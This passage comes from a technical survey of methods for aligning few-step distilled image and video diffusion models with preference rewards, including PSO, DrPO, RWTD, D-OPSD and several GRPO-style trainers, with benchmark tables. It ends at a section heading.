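Distilling the aligned teacher lowered HPS by 0.64 points and DPG-Bench by 0.51. The unaligned many-step model scores 84.08 on DPG-Bench elsewhere in the paper, so the student kept nearly four fifths of the improvement from alignment on that benchmark. Joint training beat align-then-distil by a full point on HPS, but HPS was also the training reward. On DPG-Bench, which was held out, the lead was only 0.16, and the aligned many-step model beat both students. These results are decent evidence that distillation loses some of the gain from alignment, and weaker evidence that joint training produces better images.

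Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison while developing TDM-R1, their method for training few-step students directly on rewards. They distilled a teacher already tuned with DGPO, a reinforcement learning method for many-step models. The distilled student improved quickly and then levelled off, while the student trained with TDM-R1 kept improving and finished higher. They attribute the plateau to a limit set by the teacher.

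That explanation looks incomplete. DGPO's published scores at 80 evaluations are 0.97 on GenEval and 0.96 for text rendering, while the four-step TDM-R1 models reach 0.92 and 0.95. If the teacher in the comparison scored about as high as the published DGPO models, its student levelled off well below the teacher's score, and the loss happened during distillation.

A student can also score higher than its teacher. In Miao and colleagues' table, the plain DMD2 student has a slightly higher PickScore than its teacher, SDXL. *Flash-DMD* (2025) reports students that beat their original teacher in every setting tested. One plausible reason is that reverse KL lets a student drop the teacher's less typical outputs, which can raise the average score while reducing variety.

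Aligning the teacher reduces the variety of its images, as distillation does. The DMDR paper measures variety with LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images; higher scores mean more variety. The original many-step model scores 0.684. Distilling it with plain DMD lowers the score to 0.566, and reward training without distillation lowers it to 0.560. The paper does not report a score for a student distilled from the aligned teacher.

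An experiment with simulated robots suggests why it might help to leave the teacher unaligned. *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* (2025) used diffusion models to plan the robots' movements and applied a reward when training the teacher, the student, both or neither. Every version with a reward did much better than the one without, and the best combined an ordinary teacher with a reward-trained student. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary teacher retains a full range of behaviour from which the student can select. The comparison covers only two simulated walking and hopping tasks, so it is weak evidence about image generators.

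Some losses from distillation have little to do with preferences. SD3-Turbo followed prompts slightly less well than its teacher, sometimes merging separate objects or ignoring the word "not". *Wan-Image* (2026), a report on a large image model, says that step distillation tends to damage fine facial detail and text rendering. Its developers had just used reinforcement learning to improve text rendering, among other things, so careless distillation could undo part of that work.

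### The cost of doing it twice

According to Miao and colleagues, distilling SDXL with DMD2 takes 3,840 A100 GPU-hours, or 60 hours on 64 GPUs. Teaching a model to draw one particular object, a common kind of customisation, takes about 15 minutes on a single GPU. Anyone who wants fast versions of many customised or differently aligned models would have to distil each one separately. Developers who change the reward after seeing the student's output would also have to distil again.

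The compute needed for distillation is falling. *Flash-DMD* measures training compute as batch size times training steps, and its method beats DMD2 on every benchmark the paper uses with 37.5% of DMD2's compute. With 8.3%, it still gets higher human preference scores and matches images to text about as well as DMD2. With 2.1%, it still has a higher preference score. These settings would take about 1,440, 320 and 80 GPU hours if GPU hours fell in proportion, which is only a rough assumption.

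Aligning the teacher is also slow because, as *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) points out, reward training on an undistilled model requires many-step sampling throughout. At the speeds in the DMDR table, a GPU takes two and a half to three hours to generate 1,000 batches with the many-step model and 7 to 20 minutes with the student. For images, that difference is small compared with the GPU time a DMD2 distillation takes.

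Video is more demanding. LongCat-Video's reward stage used 64 prompts per iteration, four videos per prompt and 16 sampling steps per video. That is 4,096 model evaluations per iteration and about two million over 500 iterations, not counting guidance. A four-step student would have needed a quarter as many.

### Why developers still use this order

A company that releases one main model has to distil it anyway, so aligning the teacher first adds no extra distillation. The company can also use alignment methods that already work at scale. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes aligning the many-step model with large-scale DPO, then making smaller refinements with GRPO, which scores groups of samples against each other. Rewards without a gradient pose no special problem, and the student doesn't require a new algorithm.

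One aligned teacher can also serve several students with different step counts or architectures. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) aligned a video model using four reward models, for video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion and agreement with the prompt. They used DMD to make a few-step student that still processes the whole clip at once, then converted that student into a model that generates frames in sequence, so video can stream as it is made. Aligning the original model first let them tune the balance of the four rewards before either conversion.

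Wan-Image follows the same order at large scale. Its developers combined DPO, GRPO-style training and reward gradients, which raised the win score by 15% to 50% over the supervised model, depending on the task. They then distilled the aligned model, making it more than eight times faster. They compare the student with its teacher through sample images. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) adds a step for models that handle several tasks. Its Swift-Image system trains separate experts with reinforcement learning and distils them into one model. It also uses pruning and DMD for few-step use.

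The most useful before-and-after numbers come from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model for simulating physical scenes such as driving and robotics. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then distillation to four steps. Reinforcement learning raised the total text-to-video reward from 1.23 to 1.74, and human voters preferred the resulting videos on average. On PAI-Bench, a benchmark for such scenes, distillation changed the overall score from 0.768 to 0.764 for videos generated from text and from 0.810 to 0.816 for videos generated from an image.

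The benchmark is barely sensitive to alignment, which makes these changes look negligible. All the training after pre-training had raised the text score by only 0.017, so a drop of 0.004 is about a quarter of that gain. Scoring the student with the reward model used in training would have been a more direct test, but the paper reports those rewards only for the many-step models.

*Z-Image* (2025) combines alignment and distillation, starting from a supervised model and using DMDR to build reward training into the distillation. It reports that the resulting eight-step model often produces better-looking images than its 100-step teacher.

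## Learning from ranked samples

Tuning the finished student directly on comparisons between images takes less compute than repeating the distillation. The student can also generate new images for comparison far faster than its teacher can.

### Pairwise Sample Optimization

DPO, the usual way to train on pairs, follows from the tilted distribution. Solving the formula for p* for the reward gives

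r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels because it is the same for both images. The probability of each human choice then depends only on the generator's likelihoods, and DPO trains the generator to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Pairwise Sample Optimization (PSO), which Miao and colleagues designed for distilled models, gets these likelihoods from the noise in the student's sampler. At noise level t, the student predicts the clean image f_θ and adds fresh noise z to reach a lower level s. With the straight-line mixture, that is

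x_s = (1 − s) f_θ(x_t, t, c) + s z

Given x_t, the next state is therefore Gaussian with mean μ_θ = (1 − s) f_θ and standard deviation s. PSO compares its density under the tuned student with its density under a frozen copy from before training. The logarithm of that ratio is

( ‖x_s − μ_frozen‖² − ‖x_s − μ_θ‖² ) / (2s²)

which is positive if the tuned student predicts the step better than the frozen one does. Adding these terms over the noisy steps of an image's path gives a total g, and the loss for a target image and a reference image is

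L = −E[ log σ( β ( g(target) − g(reference) ) ) ]

In an example with one pixel and one step to s = 0.5, the frozen student's mean is 0.2, the target's path goes to 0.5 and the reference's path goes to 0. Before training, the tuned and frozen students are identical, so both totals are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If an update raises the tuned student's mean to 0.3, the target's total becomes 0.1 and the reference's becomes −0.1. With β = 5, the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient shrinks as the margin between the totals grows, so pairs the student already separates well have little further effect.

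### Why a margin does less damage

A margin largely cancels the pull toward an average that makes a plain denoising loss blur the student's images. Return to the pixel that is either white (+1) or black (−1), and to the student that correctly maps a noise value of 0.8 to white. Let f be its output, w the winning pixel and l the losing one. At pure noise the network's input is the same for both images if they share the same noise, and the difference between their squared errors is

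(w − f)² − (l − f)² = −2f (w − l)

This loss has no f² term, which is what made grey the best answer under the plain loss. If people prefer white in half the pairs and black in the other half, the loss is lowest when f stays at 1, the frozen student's output. If they prefer white 80% of the time and β = 5, the best output is about 1.07. The output doesn't drift toward grey in either case, but in the second it overshoots white slightly because the margin keeps growing as the output moves away from the loser, even past the winner.

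At lower noise levels the two images give the network different inputs, so the cancellation is only partial. Miao and colleagues report that PSO keeps the student's few-step ability, and they suggest that avoiding a direct denoising loss may help.

### Existing pairs and fresh pairs

In PSO's basic form, the target image comes from a dataset and the reference is an image the student has just generated. The target has no sampling path, so training adds noise to it at the student's noise levels and uses the denoising error in place of the step density.

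The offline form takes both images from existing human comparisons and treats them this way. Miao and colleagues used 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, whose images came from two other generators. In the online form, the student draws two images for a prompt and a reward model ranks them. Because the student drew both images, both have real sampling paths with exact densities. For this version, Miao and colleagues used 4,000 prompts, with PickScore as the reward model.

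They trained LoRA adapters on three four-step students of SDXL. SDXL-Turbo comes from adversarial distillation and SDXL-LCM from consistency distillation. These are the results on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

| Student | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD2 | none | 22.35 | 0.936 | 5.94 |
| | offline PSO | 22.46 | 0.938 | 5.99 |
| | online PSO | 22.73 | 0.977 | 6.08 |
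| SDXL-Turbo | none | 22.22 | 0.930 | 5.99 |
| | offline PSO | 22.40 | 0.970 | 6.03 |
| | online PSO | 22.71 | 0.988 | 6.16 |
| SDXL-LCM | none | 21.91 | 0.672 | 5.86 |
| | offline PSO | 22.40 | 0.813 | 5.99 |
| | online PSO | 22.64 | 0.834 | 6.01 |

If PickScore points are treated as Bradley–Terry rewards, the DMD2 student's gain of 0.11 from offline training means it would win about 53% of comparisons with the original student, and the online gain of 0.38 means about 59%. PickScore is also biased towards the online version because it supplied the labels for online training. ImageReward is a fairer measure, and offline training barely improved the DMD2 student's score on these Pick-a-Pic prompts. The gain was larger on PartiPrompts, a separate set of 1,632 prompts, where ImageReward rose from 1.071 to 1.096 with offline training and to 1.170 with online training. The online student outscored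 the 50-step SDXL-DPO there (1.118), but scored lower than it on Pick-a-Pic.

Transplanting adapters worked better for the consistency student. The DMD2 adapter worked poorly on SDXL-DPO, but the LCM adapter reached a PickScore of 22.32 there, compared with 21.85 on plain SDXL. The SDXL-DPO score is close to what offline PSO achieved.

### One-step students

Because PSO leaves out the last, noiseless step, it cannot train a one-step student. The sum over steps is empty, so the loss is log 2 whatever the weights are, and the gradient is zero.

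Miao and colleagues report one-step results for SDXL-Turbo, where PickScore rose from 22.29 to 22.40 offline and 22.62 online. However, they trained the model on a four-step schedule and ran it for one step, which works because SDXL-Turbo accepts either. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) used PSO as a baseline for one-step generation. PSO raised PickScore from 22.45 to 22.56 on SDXL-Turbo but left it at 21.88 on SD-Turbo, a smaller one-step model.

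A student that can't supply a likelihood can still supply samples, and one way forward is to estimate the likelihood from those. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, draw 12 images per prompt from the student and convert them to feature vectors with a frozen image encoder φ. Up to a constant, the estimated density at an image y is

p̂(y) = average over samples x_n of exp( −‖φ(y) − φ(x_n)‖² / (2h²) )

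where h sets how far each sample's influence reaches. They do the same for the frozen student and put the estimates into the ordinary DPO loss, so the method can learn from existing human pairs. The gradient moves the student's samples toward the winner and away from the loser, with little effect on distant ones. With h = 1, the pull on a sample at distance 1 from the winner is more than twice the pull at distance 2 and about 18 times the pull at distance 3.

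Lee and colleagues prove that this loss approaches the true DPO loss as the number of samples N grows, provided that N·h^d also grows without limit, where d is the number of feature dimensions. Twelve samples are far too few for this, since N·h^d is about 10⁻²⁹ even with 100 dimensions and h = 0.5. The loss probably works because it pulls on neighbours in a sensible feature space, not because the density estimates are accurate.

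FestDPO seems to improve on both PSO and the untuned SDXL-Turbo. In a human study on 80 prompts, its images scored 4.20 for following the prompt and 3.86 for aesthetics. PSO scored 3.77 and 3.29, and the untuned SDXL-Turbo scored 3.68 and 3.15.

### Drifting toward the winners

Drifting Preference Optimization (DrPO) gives up on likelihoods and calculates directly where each sample should move. For each prompt, the student draws a batch of images, a reward model ranks them, and a frozen encoder turns them into feature vectors. The high scorers form a set of winners and the low scorers a set of losers. Each sample i has an affinity to every winner and loser, which is larger for closer ones. If m⁺ and m⁻ are its total affinities to winners and losers, and b⁺ and b⁻ are the affinity-weighted averages of their features, the sample's drift is

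V_i = m⁺ m⁻ ( b⁺ − b⁻ )

A sample moves in the direction from nearby losers to nearby winners. If a winner is at +1 and a loser at −1, a sample with affinity 0.5 to each has a drift of 0.5. A sample with affinity 0.9 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser has a drift of only 0.18, because it is already close to the winner. DrPO calculates the drift at several distance scales, normalises the results and adds them up.

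A reference drift, calculated in the same way from samples of the frozen and current students, pulls the student back toward its original distribution. Training then takes the sample's current features, adds the combined drift and treats the result as a fixed target:

L = ‖ φ(G_θ(ε)) − stopgrad( φ(G_θ(ε)) + V ) ‖²

Here G_θ is the one-step student, and "stopgrad" means that no gradient flows through the target. The gradient never passes through the reward model, so any scorer that can rank images works. With HPSv3, a large reward model, avoiding that backward pass cut the time per update to 6.2 seconds, from 21.6 with DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward's gradient into the generator.

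On SD-Turbo, DrPO raised PickScore from 21.88 to 23.49. One-step adaptations of DPO and GRPO, neither of which uses reward gradients, reached only 22.02 and 21.98. DRaFT reached 24.69, but its lead over DrPO on PartiPrompts was only 0.08. When Jiang and colleagues ranked samples with GenEval's object checks instead, the model got 43% of counting prompts right, up from 34%, and 13% of position prompts, up from 8%.

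They also trained SD-Turbo on different rewards. CLIPScore and HPSv2 are multiplied by 100 here.

| Reward used for ranking | PickScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.05 | 0.58 | 35.80 |
| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 6.39 | 1.01 | 35.24 |
| CLIPScore | 21.04 | 28.62 | 5.49 | 0.33 | 36.82 |
| HPS | 21.13 | 27.82 | 5.40 | 0.56 | 39.42 |
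| ImageReward | 21.54 | 23.98 | 6.31 | 1.63 | 32.56 |
| CLIPScore and PickScore | 23.01 | 28.60 | 6.33 | 1.01 | 37.36 |

Each run trained on a single reward raised that reward's score but lowered at least one other. Training only on rankings therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking, even though it ignores how much the rewards differ. Training on a mixture of CLIPScore and PickScore improved all five scores, and those two scores were nearly as high as when each was the only training reward.

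DrPO depends heavily on its feature space. With raw latents instead of encoder features, the aesthetic score fell to 4.54, well below the original student's. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the encoder doesn't represent the attribute being trained, such as counts or lettering, the drift may only weakly match the preference. They also tried an offline version that takes winners and losers from fixed human pairs. They describe it as fragile because most prompts have only one pair, and its images may be far from anything the student generates. In Lee and colleagues' human study, this version scored barely above the untuned model.

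### Reward-weighted transport

A ranking treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation (RWTD) keeps the size of the gaps but, like DrPO, needs no reward gradient. Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, draw 24 images per prompt from the current student and 24 from the frozen one. Within each group, an image with reward r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/β), so each weighted group approximates a tilted distribution. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.) The training target mixes the two groups:

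Q = (1 − ρ) · tilt(current student) + ρ · tilt(frozen student)

Next, the method has to decide which sample should move where. Optimal transport finds the assignment that turns the unweighted current samples into the weighted target with the least total movement in feature space. If P_ik is the share of sample i's mass that goes to target image k, with the shares adding up to 1, the update is

target features of i = (1 − η) u_i + η Σ_k P_ik v_k

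where u_i and v_k are the feature vectors of the sample and the target images. The student then learns these targets by regression, as in DrPO. Wang and colleagues set η = 0.2, so each sample aims only a fifth of the way to its destination.

For example, suppose ρ = 0 and two samples have features 0 and 10, with target weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Each sample starts with half the mass. The better sample stays at 10. The other leaves half its mass at 0 and sends half to 10, so its average destination is 5 and its new target is 1. If the method instead drew each sample's destination at random according to the weights, a quarter of the draws would send the better sample to 0. When Wang and colleagues tested random destinations, PickScore ended at 22.70, below the untrained student's 22.75. With transport, it reached 23.02.

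The mixture also makes RWTD's goal sharper than that of standard tilting. In the earlier two-picture example, ordinary tilting with β = 1 raised the better picture's probability from 0.20 to 0.40. RWTD with ρ = 0.15, the setting Wang and colleagues chose, has its fixed point at 0.86, because each round tilts a distribution that earlier rounds have already tilted. With ρ = 0, repeated tilting would eventually push the probability to 1. In practice, training on HPSv2 with ρ = 0 lowered even the HPSv2 score, from 30.31 to 28.50, and greatly reduced diversity.

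Wang and colleagues tested RWTD on SANA Sprint, a one-step student with 1.6 billion parameters. Using a graded version of GenEval as the reward raised the GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.80, mostly because the model placed objects and assigned colours correctly more often. DrPO reached 0.75, and RWTD with only the frozen student's samples (ρ = 1) levelled off near 0.77. SDXL-Turbo improved from 0.55 to 0.61.

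Those gains are on the benchmark used for training, although the test prompts were new. Training on HPSv2 and checking other scores is a harder test:

| Training | HPSv2 (trained on) | PickScore | CLIPScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.31 | 22.75 | 0.2753 | 1.148 | 0.73 |
| RWTD | 32.45 | 23.04 | 0.2761 | 1.358 | 0.75 |
| DrPO | 32.04 | 22.90 | 0.2706 | 1.291 | 0.72 |
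| DRaFT | 37.02 | 22.76 | 0.2573 | 1.312 | 0.62 |

DRaFT raised the training reward far higher, but its GenEval score fell by 0.11, a clear sign of reward hacking. RWTD improved the score in every column. Its lead over DrPO is small, and Wang and colleagues had to write their own version of DrPO for this model. Training took 121 GPU-hours with RWTD, 119 with DrPO and 315 with DRaFT.

Both DrPO and RWTD use the frozen student as their anchor, so neither can restore compositions that distillation removed. Both discard the encoder and the reward model after training, and the student still makes a single evaluation per image.

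### When only preferred images exist

Someone who wants a model to adopt a certain look often has good captioned images but nothing to rank them against. PSO can use the student's own samples as references instead. Miao and colleagues used it to teach SDXL-Turbo particular objects from about five photos each. Measured with features from the image encoder DINO, the generated images had a similarity of 0.59 to the photos, compared with 0.15 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same student and 0.61 for fine-tuning the 50-step model.

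Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *D-OPSD*, need no reference image at all. Some recent generators read their prompts through a language model, and a version of that language model that also accepts images can take its place. If the encoder receives both the caption and the target image, the generator produces variations on the target without any extra training. The same network can therefore play two roles. As the student, it receives only the caption c_s and generates an image in its usual few steps. As the teacher, it receives the caption and the target image, c_t, and makes a prediction at each of the K noisy states the student visited. The loss is

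L = (1/K) Σ_k ‖ v_θ(x_k, t_k, c_s) − stopgrad( v_teacher(x_k, t_k, c_t) ) ‖²

The student trains on states from its own sampler, with targets from a teacher network that already takes large denoising steps. Plain fine-tuning would instead add noise to the target image and train the student to recover it from states its sampler may never produce. The teacher's weights are a very slowly updated average of the student's. A frozen teacher also works, but training collapsed when the teacher used the student's current weights.

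The most demanding test was fine-tuning all the weights of Z-Image-Turbo, an eight-step student, on 25,000 anime images. FID here compares the outputs with those images.

| Training | FID | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 0.754 | 84.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2 | 0.159 | 70.0 |
| PSO | 88.4 | 0.248 | 72.7 |
| D-OPSD | 40.5 | 0.717 | 84.1 |

PSO did nearly as badly as plain fine-tuning, so a relative margin doesn't always protect few-step ability. Miao and colleagues had trained only small LoRA adapters, which limit how much a student can change. With LoRA and a handful of images, PSO kept the image quality of Z-Image-Turbo fairly high but overfitted. It matched the training images more closely than D-OPSD did, yet its CLIPScore on new scenes fell from 0.304 to 0.289, while D-OPSD's rose to 0.366. However, full fine-tuning with D-OPSD lowered the GenEval score of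 FLUX.2-klein, a four-step student, from 0.816 to 0.730.

*D-OPSD* also compares its method with fine-tuning the many-step model and then distilling it again. For a small LoRA customisation, D-OPSD took 9 GPU-hours and the two-stage method took 887. The two-stage student also had lower image quality, but it was distilled with a public DMD recipe rather than the undisclosed one used for Z-Image-Turbo.

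Good examples alone don't show the student what makes them good, which is a drawback for preference alignment. If every image in the folder is both well composed and drawn as anime, the student learns both, whereas a pair of anime images with different compositions would isolate the composition. The method also requires that the network can already reproduce the concept when given an image of it in the prompt. Otherwise, the teacher's predictions carry no useful signal and training fails.

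## Learning from scores that have no gradient

Some rewards give each finished image a score but no direction for changing it. A text-recognition program can measure what share of the letters in an image are right, and an object detector can count the dogs, but making one pixel slightly lighter almost never changes either result. A person's yes or no is just as coarse. A student can still learn from such rewards by generating several images for a prompt and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. DrPO and RWTD do this by moving samples in a feature space. Other methods need no feature encoder and are closer to the reinforcement learning that developers use on many-step models.

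### Group advantages

A student may spell a one-word sign correctly nine times in ten and a long sentence almost never, so its raw scores mostly measure how hard each prompt is. The group advantage removes this effect by comparing each image only with others for the same prompt:

A_i = ( R_i − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )

Suppose the student generates 24 images for a prompt, the reward is 1 for correct spelling and 0 otherwise, and six images are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct image has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one image is correct, its advantage is 4.80 and the others get −0.21. If all 24 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt, so the method works only on tasks where the student already succeeds sometimes.

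Lin and colleagues subtract each prompt's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids dividing by a number near zero when a prompt's rewards are nearly equal. This also reduces the advantage of rare successes. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.4, the single correct image gets an advantage of 2.4 instead of 4.8.

### Policy gradients over noisy steps

FewStepGRPO, the few-step version of FlowGRPO that Lin and colleagues built, adds noise to the student's sampler during training to supply the step probabilities that a policy gradient needs. To get from noise level t to the next level r, the student first jumps to a level s that is at or below r, then adds fresh noise z to come back up:

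x_r = (1 − r)/(1 − s) · x_s + τ z, with τ² = r² − ( (1 − r)/(1 − s) )² s²

This choice of τ gives x_r the right amount of noise for its level. The four-step student in the image experiments moves through the levels 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. On the step from 0.75 to 0.5, it can jump to 0 and add noise with τ = 0.5, or jump straight to 0.5 with τ = 0, which makes the step deterministic. The sampler picks s at random from the remaining levels.

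Training stores these steps and replays them. For each one, it computes the ratio ρ between the step's probability under the current student and under the old student, a frozen copy that drew the sample. It then maximises

min( A ρ, A · clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) )

When an image has a positive advantage, training makes each of its steps more probable, but the gradient becomes zero once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, the steps become less probable, and the gradient stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. For text rendering, Lin and colleagues set ε to 0.004, which keeps each update very small.

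The probabilities are defined partly for convenience. They come from a Gaussian whose width Lin and colleagues set separately from the noise the sampler added, which is why they call the ratio a surrogate. Setting the width separately gives the last, noiseless step a training signal, whereas PSO has no signal for that step. Another weakness is that all four steps of an image share the same advantage, even if only one of them caused the spelling mistake. The student also trains with a noisy sampler, while the evaluations use the deterministic one, which is a further weakness.

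### Regression on re-noised samples

AWM and DiffusionNFT train on only the student's finished sample x̂, not the steps that produced it. They mix x̂ with fresh noise ε to get x_t and compare the network's velocity with ε − x̂, as in ordinary diffusion training. They don't need step probabilities, so the student can sample deterministically.

AWM multiplies the squared error by the advantage. DiffusionNFT converts the advantage into a weight q between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average sample. It then builds two velocities from the trainable network v_θ and the frozen old copy v_old:

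v⁺ = v_old + λ ( v_θ − v_old )

v⁻ = v_old − λ ( v_θ − v_old )

The loss is

q ‖v⁺ − (ε − x̂)‖² + (1 − q) ‖v⁻ − (ε − x̂)‖²

The velocity v⁻ is the reflection of v⁺ across v_old. If the sample is good, the first term dominates and the network moves toward the sample. If the sample is bad, the loss pulls v⁻ toward it, which moves the network away from it.

### The two parts of each gradient

Lin and colleagues show that these gradients share one form. A velocity v at the point x_t implies a clean image, x_t − t v, so one can rewrite each loss in terms of the clean image x_θ that the student predicts. The gradient for one sample is then

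2 (∂x_θ/∂θ)ᵀ [ W_pull ( x_θ − x_ref ) − W_reward ω ( x̂ − x_base ) ]

The W_pull term contains no reward and pulls the prediction back toward a reference x_ref, which limits how far the reward can move it. The W_reward term moves the prediction in the direction from a baseline x_base to the scored sample x̂ if the signed coefficient ω is positive, and in the opposite direction if ω is negative. FewStepGRPO fits the same form, with the mean of a sampling step in place of x_θ and the noisy state the sampler reached in place of x̂. At the level of gradients, choosing between these methods means choosing the reference, the baseline and the weights.

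AWM sets the weight of the pull to zero, uses the advantage as ω, and uses the student's current prediction as the baseline. DiffusionNFT uses the old student's prediction as both the reference and the baseline, and sets ω to the advantage divided by λ, up to a limit.

The difference matters most for bad samples. For example, if the old and current students both predict 0.4 for a pixel whose value is 1 in a scored sample with an advantage of −0.5, AWM's reward term is −0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.3. This lowers the prediction, moving it away from the sample. When the prediction reaches 0.1, the term is −0.45, so the push grows as the prediction moves away. DiffusionNFT computes the push from the old prediction, so it stays at −0.3 while the pull back toward 0.4 increases. With λ = 1, the push and pull balance at a prediction of 0.1.

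AWM therefore needs other limits on how far training moves the student. Lin and colleagues clip its updates much as they do in FewStepGRPO, and all their trainers use the weak penalty on departures from the initial student.

A smaller λ weakens the pull more than the push, and the balance point moves away in proportion to 1/λ. Lin and colleagues use λ = 0.1, which would put the balance point in this example at −2.6, far outside the range of real pixels. The student doesn't get there, because it takes only one optimiser step before the old copy changes too. The old copy is a moving average of the student's weights. If it were an exact copy, the pull would be zero at the start of every update, so the pull's strength comes from the average lagging behind the student.

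### Recovering the instantaneous velocity

All of this assumes that the network predicts an instantaneous velocity, but the student predicts an average velocity u over an interval from r to t. The simplest workaround is to use the student's jump to r = 0 as its clean prediction. This trains only jumps that end at 0, and only one of the four jumps in the student's sampler ends there. Lin and colleagues use two other constructions that train jumps of every length.

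The first approach recovers the velocity from the student itself, using the MeanFlow identity v = u + (t − r) du/dt. To estimate the derivative, it evaluates the frozen old student at two points on the straight path from x̂ to ε, one slightly ahead of the current point and one slightly behind, and divides the difference between the outputs by the distance in t. It adds the same correction, (t − r) du/dt, to the current and old predictions, and no gradient flows through this term. This requires two extra forward passes per training example. FewStepGRPO uses a version of this approach, and applying it to AWM and DiffusionNFT gives MeanFlowAWM and MeanFlowNFT.

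The second construction, used in DMDAWM and DMDNFT, trains an auxiliary network, similar to DMD's fake score, to predict the mean of ε − x̂ at each noisy point. This network can supply only the baseline, because the reward can affect the student's weights only if the student itself makes the prediction x_θ. This version avoids the extra passes for the derivative, but the second network requires extra memory and training.

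| Trainer | Reference for the pull | Baseline for the reward term |
|---|---|---|
| FewStepGRPO | none | current mean of the sampling step |
| MeanFlowAWM | none | current prediction |
| DMDAWM | none | auxiliary network's prediction |
| MeanFlowNFT | old student's prediction | old student's prediction |
| DMDNFT | old student's prediction | auxiliary network's prediction |

### Teaching a student to spell

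Lin and colleagues tested all five on text rendering, starting from the same four-step AnyFlow student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward was the accuracy of the rendered text, measured by a text-recognition program. Each training round generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts, then updated a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Before training, the student's accuracy was 0.498.

| Trainer | Seconds per round | Round 50 | Round 100 | Round 150 | Round 200 |
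|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewStepGRPO | 451 | 0.599 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.776 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 496 | 0.575 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| DMDAWM | 342 | 0.698 | 0.820 | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 483 | 0.785 | 0.850 | 0.945 | 0.934 |
| DMDNFT | 346 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.897 |

MeanFlowNFT needed the fewest rounds, reaching 0.850 by round 100 after 13.4 hours on eight GPUs. The two trainers with an auxiliary network ran faster rounds but needed more of them, passing 0.85 after a little over 14 hours. FewStepGRPO improved steadily but was still below 0.8 at the end.

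The reward depends only on the lettering, so nothing in it protects the rest of the picture. For the three trainers that got that far, Lin and colleagues ran held-out metrics on the first saved checkpoint with an accuracy above 0.82:

| Trainer | Round | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.498 | 5.24 | 12.86 | 1.233 | 0.363 |
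| MeanFlowNFT | 100 | 0.850 | 4.99 | 10.64 | 0.887 | 0.306 |
| DMDNFT | 100 | 0.829 | 4.69 | 7.58 | 0.556 | 0.277 |
| DMDAWM | 200 | 0.936 | 4.49 | 5.05 | 0.092 | 0.244 |

Every held-out score fell for every trainer. DMDAWM looks by far the worst, with HPSv3 down from 12.86 to 5.05 and GenEval2 down by a third. But its checkpoint comes from round 200, because its accuracy at round 100 was 0.820, just below the cutoff. It had trained for twice as long as the others and spelled better, so it is unclear from the table how much of the harm came from the method and how much from optimizing the reward further.

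MeanFlowNFT and DMDNFT are a fairer comparison, since both checkpoints come from round 100 and have similar accuracy. DMDNFT lost 5.3 points of HPSv3, and MeanFlowNFT lost 2.2. The two methods differ mainly in how they estimate the instantaneous velocity, so in this experiment the auxiliary network reduced image quality. These are single runs, but the gap is large and all four held-out metrics give the same order.

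### Why the baseline changes the speed

MeanFlowAWM and DMDAWM differ mainly in the baseline, but ended at 0.802 and 0.936. A possible reason comes from *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026), which analyses the same family of methods on many-step models. Subtracting the group's mean reward is supposed to reduce noise in the gradient without changing its average direction. For a regression loss weighted by the advantage, the average direction stays the same only if the network's velocity equals the mean velocity of the samples it trains on. Otherwise the subtraction adds a drift proportional to the difference between the two velocities.

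Suppose that at some noisy point the samples have a mean velocity of 0.5, the network predicts 0.6, and every sample that could have led to this point has an advantage of −1. Since no sample is better than another, the rewards give no direction for changing the prediction. AWM still pushes it away from 0.5, and the gap widens with each update. If the reward term instead starts from 0.5, the pushes from the samples cancel on average. An auxiliary network trained on the samples estimates this mean. The drift is probably worse for a few-step student than for a many-step model, because the instantaneous velocity recovered from the student's long jumps is only approximate.

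The explanation fits the two AWM variants but fits the two NFT variants less well, because the auxiliary network slowed their learning a little. DiffusionNFT may have less to gain because its baseline is a frozen prediction and the drift can't compound.

Luo builds a method, iTDM, on this analysis. Apart from details such as clipping, its reward term has the same direction as DMDAWM's, and it adds a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. On the many-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, iTDM reached 0.87 on GenEval2 without collapsing and learned nearly three times as fast as DGPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM. DMDAWM has only the weak penalty, which may partly explain why its images deteriorated so much.

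### TDM-R1: learning a reward for every step

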